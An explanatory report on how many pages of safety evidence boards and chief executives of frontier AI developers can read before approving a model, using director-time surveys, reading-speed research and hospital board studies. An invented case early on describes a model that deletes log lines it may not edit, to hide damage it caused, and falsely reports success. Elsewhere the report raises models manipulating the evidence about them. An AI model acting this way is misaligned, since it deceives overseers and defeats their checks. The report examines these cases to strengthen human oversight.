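# How much safety evidence boards and executives can read before approving a frontier AI model

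## What is being asked of the people who approve frontier AI models?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Someone has to approve the model before a company trains it further, uses it internally or releases it to the public. Researchers at the company first test, for example, whether the model could help a person make a biological weapon or whether it deceives the people who operate it. They then write up their findings for whoever makes the decision.

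The write-ups are long. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a 186-page risk report in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026). A risk report is a company's assessment of its models' catastrophic risks and its safeguards against them, and it already condenses a much larger body of test results. The person who decides therefore works mostly from what other people have selected. One remedy is to require that person to read the underlying evidence too, but whether anyone could do so depends on how many pages there are and how many hours they have.

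An *approver* is a person or body whose consent a company needs before it trains a model further, uses it internally or releases it. The most obvious approver is the chief executive, who works full-time. Members of an internal safety group, a committee of senior staff that reviews test results, also work full-time but usually have other duties in the company. The board of directors is mostly part-time, because its non-executive directors do not manage the company and often hold posts elsewhere. A board may delegate the subject to a committee of a few directors, but they have no more time than the rest of the board. Some companies also answer to outside trustees, who normally have other work as well. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an independent trust with the authority to appoint a majority of Anthropic's directors.

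Not all of these people hold a veto. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated safety officer normally decide, and the board and the trust receive the risk report afterwards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal group recommended and the chief executive or a delegate decided. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that company safety frameworks sometimes lack "clear decision authority". Without it, a rule about what decision-makers must read is of little use, because it is unclear who has to follow it.

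### The layers between the evidence and the decision

*Primary evidence* consists of the test results, transcripts of what the model did, methods and raw data that findings rest on. A *summary layer* is any document that condenses this evidence for a reader further up the approval chain, from a technical report to a one-page brief. Most approvals involve several summary layers.

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model will hide its mistakes when programming. Testers give it 2,000 programming tasks. In each task, a log file records the model's actions, and the model does not have permission to edit the file.

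| Layer | What it contains in the invented case | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Raw transcripts | The full record of 2,000 runs. In one of them the model damages a database, writes in its reasoning that the log will raise questions, deletes two lines and reports success. | 40,000 pages |
| Test log | An AI classifier's flags on 31 runs, and the verdict of two researchers who read those 31 and confirmed tampering in 14 (0.7% of all runs). | One spreadsheet |
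| Technical report | The 0.7% rate, a description of extra training, and a retest with 2 cases in 2,000 runs (0.1%). An appendix records that the retest used mostly short tasks, whereas 11 of the original 14 cases came from long ones. | 12 pages |
| Risk report | A statement that tampering was rare and fell sevenfold after training, with a judgement that the risk of undetected sabotage is very low. | One paragraph |
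| Executive summary | "Testing found no behaviour that should delay release." | One line |

Nobody in this chain has lied, but the approver does not learn that the model gave a motive for concealment, because a count of cases does not include motives. The approver also does not learn that the sevenfold fall may be due more to shorter tasks than to better training, because that caveat is in an appendix two layers below the page the approver reads. The researchers read only the 31 runs that the classifier flagged, so nobody knows how many of the other 1,969 also contained tampering.

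Directors would find this material in the *board pack*, the set of papers they receive before a meeting. The pack might include a half-page executive summary with the risk report attached, alongside the quarterly accounts and a proposal on executive pay.

Real companies use similar layers under various names. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, staff ran automated tests and compiled the results into a Capabilities Report, along with "any noteworthy observations" that should affect their interpretation. Somebody on the testing side had to judge which observations were noteworthy. A separate Safeguards Report covered the protections around the model and the remaining risk. The internal safety group assessed both reports and sent a recommendation upward. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* finds the same kind of compression in companies' published documents, which condense internal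 test evidence into scorecards, charts and statements about thresholds.

System cards and safety cases also belong among the summary layers. A system card, which a company publishes with a model, describes the model's tests and their results. Risk reports also assess overall risk and give the company's reasons for going ahead, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sets out a process in which the developer typically prepares the case before a major decision, an independent third party reviews it, and decision-makers such as the board or a regulator then receive it.

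### The argument for reading source material

The strongest version of the demand is that no one should approve a model without personally reading a meaningful part of the primary evidence. The invented case illustrates one reason for this. People who summarize evidence must guess which details matter to the reader above them, and an honest guess can still be wrong. An approver who reads only the summary cannot tell when that has happened.

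The people who write the summary may also want a particular answer. Williams and Freund, who study AI governance at the research organisation GovAI, note that Anthropic sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so it will "effectively be grading its own homework". They are concerned with what the public can check, but it is a modest inference that approvers inside the company face the same problem, since the staff who draft a risk report work for an organisation that earns money by releasing models. Anthropic partly addresses this by having colleagues criticise the draft for weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and by giving approvers that criticism along with the report. This helps only to the extent that the critics checked the transcripts themselves.

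The newest reason is that AI systems now do much of the selecting. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents generate test data and test environments, and summarise, filter and analyse evaluation findings. It also reports that in the monitoring of AI agents working inside Anthropic, which is separate from pre-release testing, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. AI systems filter and summarise the flags, and people then review about 50 of the transcripts, or one in 2,000. People still make the release decisions. But if the model under review, or a closely related model, helped to prepare the evidence, an approver who reads only the summary may be relying on the system whose trustworthiness is in question. Anthropic's policy recommends that, once AI systems can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research,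 developers carefully analyse whether those systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

There is also some evidence that people defer to what an AI system shows them. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which each participant's AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour one option, and participants chose that option 86% of the time. They give no comparison rate for people without such an agent, so the figure does not show how much of the agreement the agents caused.

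Explicit demands that the people approving frontier AI models read the underlying safety evidence are hard to find, and the closest proposals are for something different. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) want decision-makers to demonstrate that they understand a safety case, but accept that they will rarely reconstruct every argument in it. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to disclose how they keep human approvers from rubber-stamping what AI agents propose. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require the board's consent for models above a certain level of capability, but they leave open what the directors should read first. A closer example comes from outside AI. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 criticised NASA for relying on briefing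 slides instead of technical papers, although technical papers are also summaries.

Asking approvers to read the primary evidence has weaknesses apart from the time it takes. That evidence is also selective, because someone chose which tests to run, and Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, observes that no outsider can currently confirm that a test transcript is complete. An approver inside the company could check more easily than an outsider but would still need help. A good summary can also improve a decision. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) studied people approving single actions by AI agents and found that they understood more when they had a summary as well as the evidence. However, it calls such a summary "a new point of trust" and asks that every claim in it link to evidence the reviewer can inspect. These objections leave a narrower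 claim intact, that approvers need some way to check the summary against the underlying evidence.

### Receiving, opening, reading and understanding

An approver can receive a document, open it, read it through, or understand it well enough to challenge it. Each can happen without the next, but people arguing about whether approvers "saw" the evidence often confuse the four. A distribution list proves that an approver received a document. A document system's access log can show that someone opened a file, and perhaps for how long. It is harder to establish that an approver read the document through, and the evidence is usually their own word. Their understanding becomes clear only when someone questions them, or when they ask a question that the authors had not prepared for.

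Company rules tend to be most specific about who receives safety information. Anthropic commits to "promptly share" the approved risk report with its board and trust, and OpenAI promised its board's safety committee "visibility into processes" and the power to require more information. The executives who decide must review the material, but neither policy specifies how much of it they must read or how closely.

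Barrett and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt to describe the far end of the scale. In their scheme a decision-maker should be able to do five things with a safety case:

- trace why its main claims follow from the evidence;
- explain it in their own words;
- predict how it would change if a piece of evidence turned out weaker;
- challenge it with plausible objections;
- say how it would have to be revised to support the decision.

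Barrett and colleagues suggest exercises to test a decision-maker's understanding, such as defending the case without automated assistance or responding to a plausible but flawed argument written by an AI. The decision-maker also keeps a register of what they do not understand and notes whether the decision depends on each entry. A gap is acceptable if the decision does not depend on it. Otherwise, the approver must close the gap, decline to decide, or defer to someone else's understanding and state why that trust is justified. The tests were devised for an invented robotics company and have not yet been tried on real decision-makers, so nobody knows how many chief executives or directors would pass, or how long they would need to prepare.

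Reading more pages does not by itself move a person along this scale. In the invented case, a director who read the whole risk report would still not know about the short tasks in the retest, while one who read only the executive summary but asked whether the retest used the original tasks would have found the weak point quickly. The work of specialist reviewers also suggests that much of understanding comes from asking questions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined a single section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that METR drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions about specific parts of the report. Few part-time directors could put that much work into one section.

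### Why company and hospital boards are the comparison

There is little direct data on how the people who approve AI models read, so the best substitute is research on the boards of companies and hospitals. Like AI approvers, board members are a small group of senior people who answer for a decision, depend on papers written by staff they are meant to supervise, and often lack the training to redo the analysis. Hospital boards are closer in subject matter because they too must judge from reports whether an organisation is keeping people from harm.

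Applying figures from these boards to an AI company still requires inference, and the differences between them could make the figures too high or too low. Most directors in such studies are part-time, whereas the person who decides on an AI model is often a full-time executive. An executive can clear a day for one decision or call in the researcher who ran the test, but running a company fills most of the week. Board figures should therefore fit non-executive directors and trustees reasonably well, but may understate what a chief executive could read if the decision took priority.

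The task also differs, because approving a model is a single technical decision, while a board exercises general oversight and may cover accounts, strategy, appointments and pay in one meeting. Concentrating on one question should allow deeper reading, but a page of test methods takes longer to absorb than a page of minutes. It is not obvious how to weigh these two effects against each other.

Hospital safety data is also easier to interpret than AI evidence. Infections and falls happen every month, so a board can track their rates and compare them with those of other hospitals. The catastrophes that risk reports address have not happened, so AI approvers see measurements of stand-ins, such as the rate of log tampering in a test. They have to judge how much these measurements indicate about the real danger, which hospital directors seldom have to do.

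## How many hours do directors and chief executives have for this work?

A non-executive director of a large American company spends roughly 240 to 300 hours a year on one board, or five or six hours a week. This includes meetings, travel and conversations as well as reading. A chief executive works ten times as many hours but has to divide them among all of the company's business.

### Hours on one board

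The recruitment firm Spencer Stuart has published two very different averages for directors of public companies, 321 hours a year in 2023 and 242 in July 2024. The later figure is the better one. The gap comes mostly from differences in who answered. The 2023 survey had 743 respondents, but its figure for hours came from a follow-up with only 95 of them, and the separate averages for public and private companies imply that about 70 of those sat on public boards. The 2024 average draws on all 751 American respondents, about 460 of them from public companies. Spencer Stuart (2024) warns against comparing the two years. A real fall of a quarter is also hard to reconcile with the 70% of respondents in 2024 who said that their hours had risen.

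Both surveys counted preparation, travel and attendance at board and committee meetings. The 2023 survey asked about each director's "most complex board". The 2024 survey probably did too, or asked something similar, because Spencer Stuart's *Governance in Uncertain Times* (2025) reports that its past surveys found an average of about 20 hours a month on a director's most demanding board. A less demanding board may well take less time. Directors of private companies reported about 150 hours in both years. The public-company figure is probably a closer match for private AI developers, because they are far larger and more closely watched than most private companies.

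The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), an American membership body, reports somewhat higher numbers. Its 2025 survey, which 251 people answered in the autumn of 2024, found an average of "nearly 300 hours", according to *Directors Should Prepare to Address Five Board Dilemmas in 2025* (van der Oord and Sikora, 2024). Four months later, *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom* (Sikora, 2025) put the average from the same survey at more than 300. The two reports differ slightly, so the figure is best treated as approximate.

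Both articles describe a rise from under 250 hours in 2015, which suggests an increase of about a fifth in ten years. But the increase is closer to 8% when measured from the average of 278 hours that NACD (2014) reported a year earlier, based on a survey of more than 1,000 directors. There is no new total for 2026, but there is evidence that hours are rising. *Boards Shift Their Focus to Execution* (Van der Oord and Sikora, 2025) reports that 62% of directors said their boards were adding strategy discussions to meetings, and more than 45% said they were talking more between meetings.

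European and global studies usually count days. At eight hours a day, they land in much the same place:

- Non-executive directors of euro-area banks declare an average of 28 days a year (224 hours), up from 22 in 2019, according to ECB (2026), the European Central Bank's latest benchmarking exercise. Chairs of bank boards declare 64 days.
- Most respondents to Egon Zehnder's *Rethinking Board Motivation*, a 2023 study by another recruitment firm, put a directorship at 20 to 40 days (160 to 320 hours) and a board chair's role at 40 to 60. They allowed 20 days either way on both.
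- Directors in McKinsey's *A time for boards to act* reported 24 days (192 hours), which was less than in the consultancy's previous survey.

### How the hours divide

Directors spend about a quarter of their time reading. The most detailed breakdown comes from NACD's 2015 survey, which Posner summarised on a blog run by the law firm Cooley. Directors in that survey reported 248 hours in total.

| Activity | Hours a year | Share |
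|---|---|---|
| Board and committee meetings | 73 | 29% |
| Reviewing reports and other materials | 61 | 25% |
| Travel | 38 | 15% |
| Informal meetings and conversations with management | 30 | 12% |
| Director education | 19 | 8% |
| Representing the company in public | 8 | 3% |
| Other | 20 | 8% |

Those 61 hours had to cover every board pack and committee paper of the year. If directors still spend the same share of their time reading, a director with 242 hours reads for about 60 of them, and one with 300 hours for about 74. That share is more than ten years old, and video meetings may since have freed some travel time for reading.

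Directors would also have to divide their time between reading about safety and checking documents they feel obliged to review for legal reasons. In March 2026, NACD (2026) surveyed 189 people, most of them independent directors, about company filings. Two-thirds said they were spending more time than four years earlier on the proxy statement, which goes to shareholders before they vote, and just over half said the same about management's commentary in the annual report.

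The yearly total includes committee work. In Spencer Stuart's 2023 survey, 43% of public-company directors spent six hours or more a month on audit committee work, including meetings and preparation, and 18% spent ten or more. Only 27% spent at least six hours a month on work for the committee that sets executive pay, and 15% spent that long on work for the committee that nominates directors. A committee overseeing AI safety would presumably resemble the audit committee, since its members would also have to check technical material that staff had prepared.

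In *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*, Tonello, Marchis-Mouren and Jones found that nearly half of American financial firms have a separate risk committee, but few companies in other industries do. In those industries, the audit committee usually oversees risk. An AI company that followed this pattern would give its safety evidence to its audit committee, whose members already have more to read than other directors.

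Boards meet about once a month. The 100 large listed companies in Egon Zehnder's study averaged 11 board meetings a year and had four committees. Meetings have also become longer since the early 2000s. Diligent Institute's *What Directors Think 2023* (2023) reviews two decades of surveys, in which the share of directors whose average meeting lasted a full day rose from under 5% to 39% by 2010. Even a full day leaves little time for any one subject. If a board met 11 times a year and its directors spent 73 hours in meetings, they would have less than seven hours for each round of board and committee meetings. Several directors in Spencer Stuart's 2024 survey said that management presentations take up a lot of meeting time.

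Boards spend more time on strategy than on any other activity. In 2025, the recruitment firm Russell Reynolds Associates asked 919 directors to rank nine activities by how much time their board had spent on them in the previous year. *Three Areas Where Boards Spend Their Time But Don't See Results*, by O'Kelley, Fields and colleagues, reports that strategic planning and company-wide risk review ranked highest. Strategy was among the top two activities for 85% of directors, and choosing the next chief executive was for 35%. The ranking does not show how many hours boards spent on risk, and "risk" in these surveys covers everything from cybersecurity to politics.

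In a 2013 survey reported in McKinsey's *High-performing boards* (2014), directors who rated their board's impact as very high said they spent 40 days a year on board work, including five on business risk. Those who rated it moderate or low said they spent 19 days, including two on risk. These answers don't show that the extra days caused the impact, because the same directors reported both, and those who work harder may think better of the result. At eight hours a day, the time spent on risk comes to roughly 16 to 40 hours a year for all of a company's risks, including meetings.

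### Chief executives

Under the Anthropic and OpenAI policies described earlier, the chief executive makes or shares in the release decision. Researchers have recorded chief executives' days as they happened, so the evidence on how they spend their time is better than the evidence on directors.

Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria of Harvard Business School followed 27 chief executives of large companies for 13 weeks each and published the results as *How CEOs Manage Time* (2018). The executives' assistants logged their bosses' activities in 15-minute blocks, around the clock. The executives worked 62.5 hours a week on average. They spent 72% of that time in meetings and the other 28%, about 17.5 hours, working alone.

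Not much of that solitary time suits reading a long technical document. Some of it went on email, and 59% of it came in blocks of an hour or less. Only 18%, or about three hours a week, came in blocks of two hours or more. A chief executive who spent all of those longer blocks on one safety decision for a month would have about 13 hours for it.

The larger study, *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* (2020) by Oriana Bandiera, Andrea Prat, Stephen Hansen and Raffaella Sadun, covers 1,114 chief executives of manufacturing firms in six countries. Interviewers phoned each executive or an assistant every day for one week to go through the day's activities. The executives worked about 50 hours that week. They spent 70% of that time with other people, in person or remotely, and 30% on activities such as travel and preparing for meetings. That leaves at most 15 hours a week for reading, and less after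 travel.

The two studies agree fairly well, considering how different the companies were. Neither sample consisted of AI developers, so applying the numbers to an AI company is an inference. The head of an AI company may read more technical material than the head of a manufacturer, but investors, customers and the press also want the most from a chief executive around a release. The designated safety officer and members of an internal safety group should have more time for the subject, though studies of chief executives cannot show how much.

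### Weak points in the measurements

Directors estimate their hours from memory, since few people record the time they spend on board papers, and they have some reason to report a high number. Bank directors have a stronger reason, because their figures come from applications in which the supervisor checks whether a candidate has enough time for the post. The ECB cautions that these declarations may not fully reflect the time directors spend.

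The samples are small and self-selected. NACD emailed survey invitations to people in its member database and received 328 replies that year (NACD, 2023). The 2026 edition of the same survey had 192 respondents (NACD, 2026). People who join a directors' association and answer its questionnaires may be more conscientious than the average director, but the busiest directors may not reply at all, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

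Directors also vary widely around these averages. In the ECB's latest data, bank directors declared from 10 to 60 days a year, and ECB (2019) found a range of 2 to 116 days in the earlier exercise. Some of this variation must reflect the size of the bank, but some probably reflects how seriously directors take the job.

A yearly average is a poor guide to a crisis, when a director may do weeks of work in a few days. European guidelines for bank boards, reproduced by Better Regulation, require members to be able to cope with periods of unusually heavy work, such as mergers and restructurings. An unusually dangerous AI model might justify the same effort, but directors seem less likely to sustain it for every release if a company releases several models a year.

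Most directors cannot give all their board time to one company either. Independent directors of S&P 500 companies sit on 2.1 boards on average, according to Spencer Stuart's 2025 article, and Tonello and colleagues found that companies that limit the number of board seats typically allow four. Four seats at 242 hours each would take nearly 970 hours, about half of a full-time working year. A retired director could manage that, but trouble at one company can easily leave too little time for the others.

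### Low, middle and high estimates

The three yearly totals for a part-time director are Spencer Stuart averages for private companies in 2024, public companies in 2024 and public companies in 2023. An individual director's hours can fall well outside that range.

No survey cited here gives a total for committee chairs, so the estimate adds 66 hours a year to each of the director's figures. This assumes that a chair spends ten hours a month on the committee and an ordinary member spends four and a half. Chairs of whole boards reported 292 hours in NACD's 2015 survey and the equivalent of 512 in the ECB's latest data, so the middle result for committee chairs, about 310 hours, is plausible.

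The chief executive's low and middle annual totals are the weekly hours from the two diary studies multiplied by 48 working weeks. The high total assumes 62.5 hours a week for all 52 weeks. The reading estimates for directors and committee chairs use the 25% share from 2015. The chief executive's reading figure is all time spent working alone, including email.

| Role | Low | Middle | High | Basis of the yearly total | Reading or time alone, middle case (inferred) |
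|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time director, one board | 148 | 242 | 321 | Measured, from directors' own estimates | 60 |
| Committee chair, one board | 215 | 310 | 385 | Inferred | 75 |
| Chief executive, all work | 2,400 | 3,000 | 3,250 | Inferred from measured weekly hours | 840 |

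## How long are board packs, and how much of them is read?

The average board pack was 220 pages long in 2025, 27% longer than in 2019, and directors spend about four hours reading it before a meeting. These figures come from *Effective board reporting* (Pantelides, 2026), a report by Board Intelligence, which sells board-reporting software, and the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland, a professional body for company secretaries. Of the 1,857 directors and governance staff who responded, 63% were not confident that directors had fully read the pack.

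The page count is the most reliable of these numbers. Pantelides describes the four hours as anecdotal. The 63% figure measures respondents' confidence, and many of them were judging other people's reading. The answers came from online tools that help organisations assess the quality and cost of their board papers, so the sample probably over-represents organisations that were already unhappy with their papers.

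Boards and committees also meet 34% more often than in 2019. If committee papers have grown as fast as board packs, directors now receive about 70% more pages a year. They don't appear to spend any more time reading for each meeting.

### Larger companies and banks

*The state of board effectiveness in 2025* (Pantelides, Board Intelligence) reports that the average board pack at businesses with a turnover above £500 million is 294 pages, up from 267 in 2023. With committee papers, directors of the largest companies receive nearly 600 pages "every month". The article says the average board meets eight times a year, so the 600 pages probably cover one round of meetings rather than a calendar month.

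American packs are similar in length. Directors can receive between 300 and more than 500 pages across board and committee meetings in a short period, according to Governance Intelligence's *Directors are drowning in board papers but governance teams are fighting back* (2026). The Society for Corporate Governance, an association of company secretaries and in-house lawyers, published a report on board materials with Board Intelligence in 2026. Half of the organisations in the report had heard from directors that the materials were too long. Governance Intelligence reports that 43% had heard they were too detailed, but the Society's own summary, *Directors Want Less Volume, More Insight* (Morrison), gives nearly a third.

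Financial firms have the longest packs. *Information overload* (2019), a report based on interviews by the British accountancy body ICAEW, found that their packs often ran to a thousand pages or more, not counting the annual report. Audit and risk committee papers typically took up 300 to 400 pages. These figures are general descriptions, but an Australian regulator has counted the pages in actual risk committee papers. No survey of pack length covers AI developers, but a frontier AI developer probably resembles a bank more than an average company, because its board also oversees technical risks that outsiders watch closely.

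Board Intelligence contributed to most of this research and gains business if packs look too long, but complaints about board papers also appear elsewhere. *Survey Highlights Opportunities to Enhance Board Materials & Practices* (Morrison, 2026) reports that only 22% of the 701 directors, executives and governance staff in a Nasdaq survey thought their board materials needed no improvement. Many of the others wanted executive summaries, earlier distribution and more concise papers. The writing may be less of a problem than the volume, since 75% of respondents in the institute's research found their papers easy to read.

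### Where the four hours come from

The four-hour figure is older than the 2026 report. Van Gaver's *In the boardroom, size matters* describes a survey that Board Intelligence ran with Cambridge Judge Business School, which ICAEW dates to 2017. The survey found an average reading time of just under four hours per pack, 30% more than in 2011. But it had only 50 respondents, of whom 72% were company secretaries, who assemble packs for other people to read, and five were non-executive directors.

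The figure is at least consistent with the time directors spend reading each year. American directors' own estimates imply that they spend about 60 hours a year reading for one public company. Eight board packs at four hours each would take 32 of those hours and leave 28 for everything else. A director on two committees that each met five times a year would then have less than three hours for each set of committee papers.

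Pantelides's article reports that the average board meeting at a business with a turnover above £100 million has 11 agenda items. A director who divided the four hours of reading evenly would spend about 22 minutes on each. Directors presumably spend longer on papers that require a major decision, which leaves less time for the others.

Directors may have few days to read their papers. In the institute's research, directors always receive them five working days before the meeting in only 48% of organisations, and rarely or never do in 17%.

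### Can directors read more than 30 pages an hour?

Van Gaver says a reader who knows the content and reads for comprehension can read at most 30 pages an hour. At that speed, they can finish 120 pages in four hours, so Board Intelligence concluded that almost half of the average pack goes unread. The company says the reading speed comes from its advisory work and doesn't describe any test of it. ICAEW then presented this maximum for well-prepared readers as what a person can read "on average".

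In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300. The time each page takes depends on how many words it holds. A page of single-spaced text holds about 500 words, and a slide or a page with a large chart might hold 250.

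| Kind of reading | Words a minute | Pages an hour at 500 words | Pages an hour at 250 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast end of the usual range | 300 | 36 | 72 |
| Average for non-fiction | 238 | 29 | 57 |
| Difficult text, in one experiment | 182 | 22 | 44 |
| Reading to answer questions from memory, in one experiment | 93 | 11 | 22 |

Thirty pages an hour is therefore close to the average for full pages of ordinary prose, but many people read faster and many pages hold fewer words. An average reader could finish a 220-page pack in four hours if the pages averaged 260 words, not counting extra time for charts. At 500 words a page, the same reader would need more than seven hours. Finishing in four would mean reading about 460 words a minute, close to the 450 that one researcher cited by Brysbaert classed as skimming. None of the surveys reports the number of words per page in board packs,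 so the claim that almost half goes unread is a rough guess.

Technical material takes longer to read for several reasons. One is that its words tend to be longer, and Brysbaert found that average word length predicts reading speed fairly well in English. His formula multiplies 238 by 4.6, the average number of letters per word in non-fiction, and divides by the text's own average. For a text averaging 5.4 letters per word, the formula predicts 203 words a minute. In the experiment behind the table's third row, people read passages with words of that length more slowly, at 182 words a minute.

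Unfamiliar terms also slow readers down. *PoTeC*, a 2025 eye-tracking study of physics and biology students reading German texts, found that students spent longer on specialist terms, and that they read faster and reread less in their own subject. A director with no background in machine learning would read a paper on model evaluations more slowly, and reread more of it, than a specialist would.

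Reading speed also depends on why people are reading. *The Myth of Normal Reading* (Huettig and Ferreira, 2022) argues that there is no normal reading speed for this reason. In the experiment behind the table's last row, people knew they would have to answer questions without looking back at the text. Directors who want to challenge a paper in a meeting are in a similar position, except that they can keep the paper in front of them.

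Most participants in Brysbaert's studies were university students who knew they were being tested. In one study he reviews, students under observation read a textbook chapter in 34 minutes, while others took 69 minutes at home and understood it no better. Reading also slows after about age 60 to 65, which many directors have reached. An approver reading dense technical papers would more realistically get through 11 to 22 full pages an hour than 30. Pantelides's 2026 report gives a similarly wide range for an average pack, seven to 20 hours, or 11 to 31 pages an hour.

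### Why packs keep growing

People who write board papers often do not know what the board wants, so they include everything it might ask about. One finance chief called the result "saturation bombing". In the institute's research, only 56% of organisations gave management a clear and detailed brief, and 31% sent inconsistent or conflicting signals. Where writers had a clear brief, 49% of directors rated the packs good or excellent, compared with 14% where writers did not. Well-run organisations probably write better briefs and better papers, so the brief may not explain the whole difference.

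ICAEW found that executives often consider it easier to present a mass of data than to condense it for the board. Electronic packs can also be longer than printed ones, because nobody has to print, bind or carry the extra pages, and authors can add more at the last minute.

Directors also make packs longer. ICAEW found that some are more comfortable with unfiltered data, and their requests lengthen the pack for everyone else. A participant in one of its discussions described returning to a board that kept asking for more before it would approve something. The same directors may complain about length, because each request seems reasonable on its own.

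A long paper also protects its author. Executives who hand over unfiltered information can feel they are "not hiding" anything, as ICAEW puts it, and if something later goes wrong, they can point to the page where they disclosed it. British financial regulation may have strengthened this motive by making senior managers personally responsible for their areas. In van Gaver's survey, 92% of the packs that had grown contained more reporting on compliance and regulation, and 88% contained more on risk. But about two-thirds of the packs that had not grown also gave these subjects more attention, so extra risk reporting does not always make a pack longer.

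NACD's *Board Packs* (2024), produced with Board Intelligence, recommends no more than ten pages for a report and fewer than 200 for a pack, including appendices. One American director called appendices and slides "a parking lot for lazy thinking". Page limits help less when they don't cover the whole pack, because writers can move material to the back.

The staff who write an AI company's risk report probably face the same pressures, though no study has examined them. If an accident happened, having left out a worrying transcript could look like concealment, whereas including 500 harmless ones takes almost no effort. A rule that approvers must receive the primary evidence could therefore make the pack longer without getting them to read more.

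### Reading with AI

Many directors now use AI to prepare for meetings, but estimates of how many vary widely. For *Board use of AI* (2026), Deloitte and the Society for Corporate Governance surveyed 92 public and 14 private companies in March and April 2026. The respondents were mostly company secretaries, in-house lawyers and other governance staff. At the public companies, 71% of respondents did not know whether their directors had used AI for meeting-related work in the previous six months, and nearly half said their company did not expressly support it.

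Directors themselves report using generative AI far more. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reports that 82% of 104 surveyed directors of American public companies had used it in their board work during the previous six months, up from 66% in September 2025. OnBoard, which sells board software, puts the share at 92% in its *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey*.

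These results are compatible, because a company secretary can't see what a director types into ChatGPT at home. The higher figures also cover any board work, including learning about an unfamiliar subject. Fewer directors seem to use AI on the papers themselves. *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom*, a survey by the Norwegian School of Economics, found that 40% of board members reported using it to pre-read and summarise board materials. That share may be too high for directors in general, because the 777 respondents chose to take part and 57% of them used AI every day.

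Pantelides's 2026 report recommends AI for some of this work. A summary can show a director which papers deserve the most time, and a search can find every passage on a subject or connect a paper to an earlier decision. Search may be more valuable for safety evidence, since it could lead a director to a caveat that appears in an appendix but not in the executive summary. Pantelides warns that directors cannot rely only on AI summaries or AI-suggested questions. A court has also remarked on long packs and AI summaries.

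In Deloitte's survey, only 8% of public companies had told directors to review AI output, validate its sources or check its accuracy. Only 5% of respondents in the institute's research were confident that their organisation used AI smartly in board reporting.

An AI summary adds another layer of summary. Authors also use AI to draft executive summaries, so a director may read one model's summary of another model's summary. At an AI company, either model could be the one under review.

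### What nobody has measured

No published study has recorded which pages of a board pack directors open, or how long they spend on each. But 97% of the organisations in the Society's research distribute their materials through board portals or other online platforms, and a portal could log every page view. Those logs would at least show which pages nobody had opened.

Brysbaert notes that e-reader companies hold detailed records of how people read but rarely release them, for privacy reasons. One exception is a study of 8,000 users of a Russian e-book app, who averaged 150 words a minute over three million reading sessions. Russian needs fewer words than English, so this equals about 187 words a minute in English, well below the speeds that most laboratory studies find. Companies probably have another reason to avoid page-level logs of their board packs, since a shareholder who sued the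 board could use them to show that directors had not opened a warning.

Researchers could time volunteer directors as they read a mock pack containing a technical safety paper, then question them about it, without access to confidential logs. This would replace the assumed number of words per page with a measured one and test whether 11 to 22 pages an hour is realistic for people of directors' age and background.

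## How much time do hospital boards give to safety, and does it help patients?

Most hospital boards spend a quarter of their meeting time or less on the quality and safety of care. Hospitals whose boards spend more tend to score better on measures of quality and safety, but the evidence doesn't show that the extra time is the reason.

Hospitals are relevant here because researchers have compared the time their boards spend on safety with how well the hospitals treat patients. The surveys of company directors described earlier record hours, but no outcome comparable to an infection rate. Hospital researchers usually ask about "quality", which includes safety but also covers whether care is effective, prompt, efficient and fair, so a board that spends a quarter of its time on quality may spend much less on safety alone.

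### What boards report about their time

Parand, Dopson and colleagues (2014), in *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety*, reviewed 19 studies from a search that ended in November 2010. They concluded that boards spent less than half their time on quality and safety in every study that measured it, and that most boards spent 25% or less. They cite four studies for the 25% figure, but one of them is about nurse managers, not boards.

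The surveys in their table still support the conclusion. Vaughn and colleagues (2006), Jiang and colleagues (2008) and Jha and Epstein (2010) surveyed American hospitals. Baker and colleagues (2010) surveyed Canadian health organisations, and Prybil and colleagues (2010) surveyed American health systems, which each run several hospitals.

| Survey | Who answered | Time on quality and safety |
|---|---|---|
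| Vaughn and colleagues | Senior executives at 413 hospitals | 72% of boards spent a quarter of their time or less, and about 5% spent more than half |
| Jiang and colleagues | 562 hospital and health-system leaders | 41% of boards spent more than 20% of meeting time |
| Jha and Epstein | 722 board chairs | 42% of boards spent at least 20% |
| Baker and colleagues | Board chairs and others at 79 organisations | A third of boards spent 25% or more |
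| Prybil and colleagues | 123 health-system chief executives | Boards spent 23% on average, compared with 25% on finance and 27% on strategy |

In each of the first four surveys, at least 58% of boards spent a quarter of their time or less. A study of 30 American hospitals by Joshi and Hines (2006) may be an exception. Chief executives estimated the share of meetings devoted to quality at 35%, and board chairs at 27%. But the review also describes this figure as the share of meetings that had quality on the agenda, so it may not measure time. The gap between the two groups' answers suggests that such estimates are rough.

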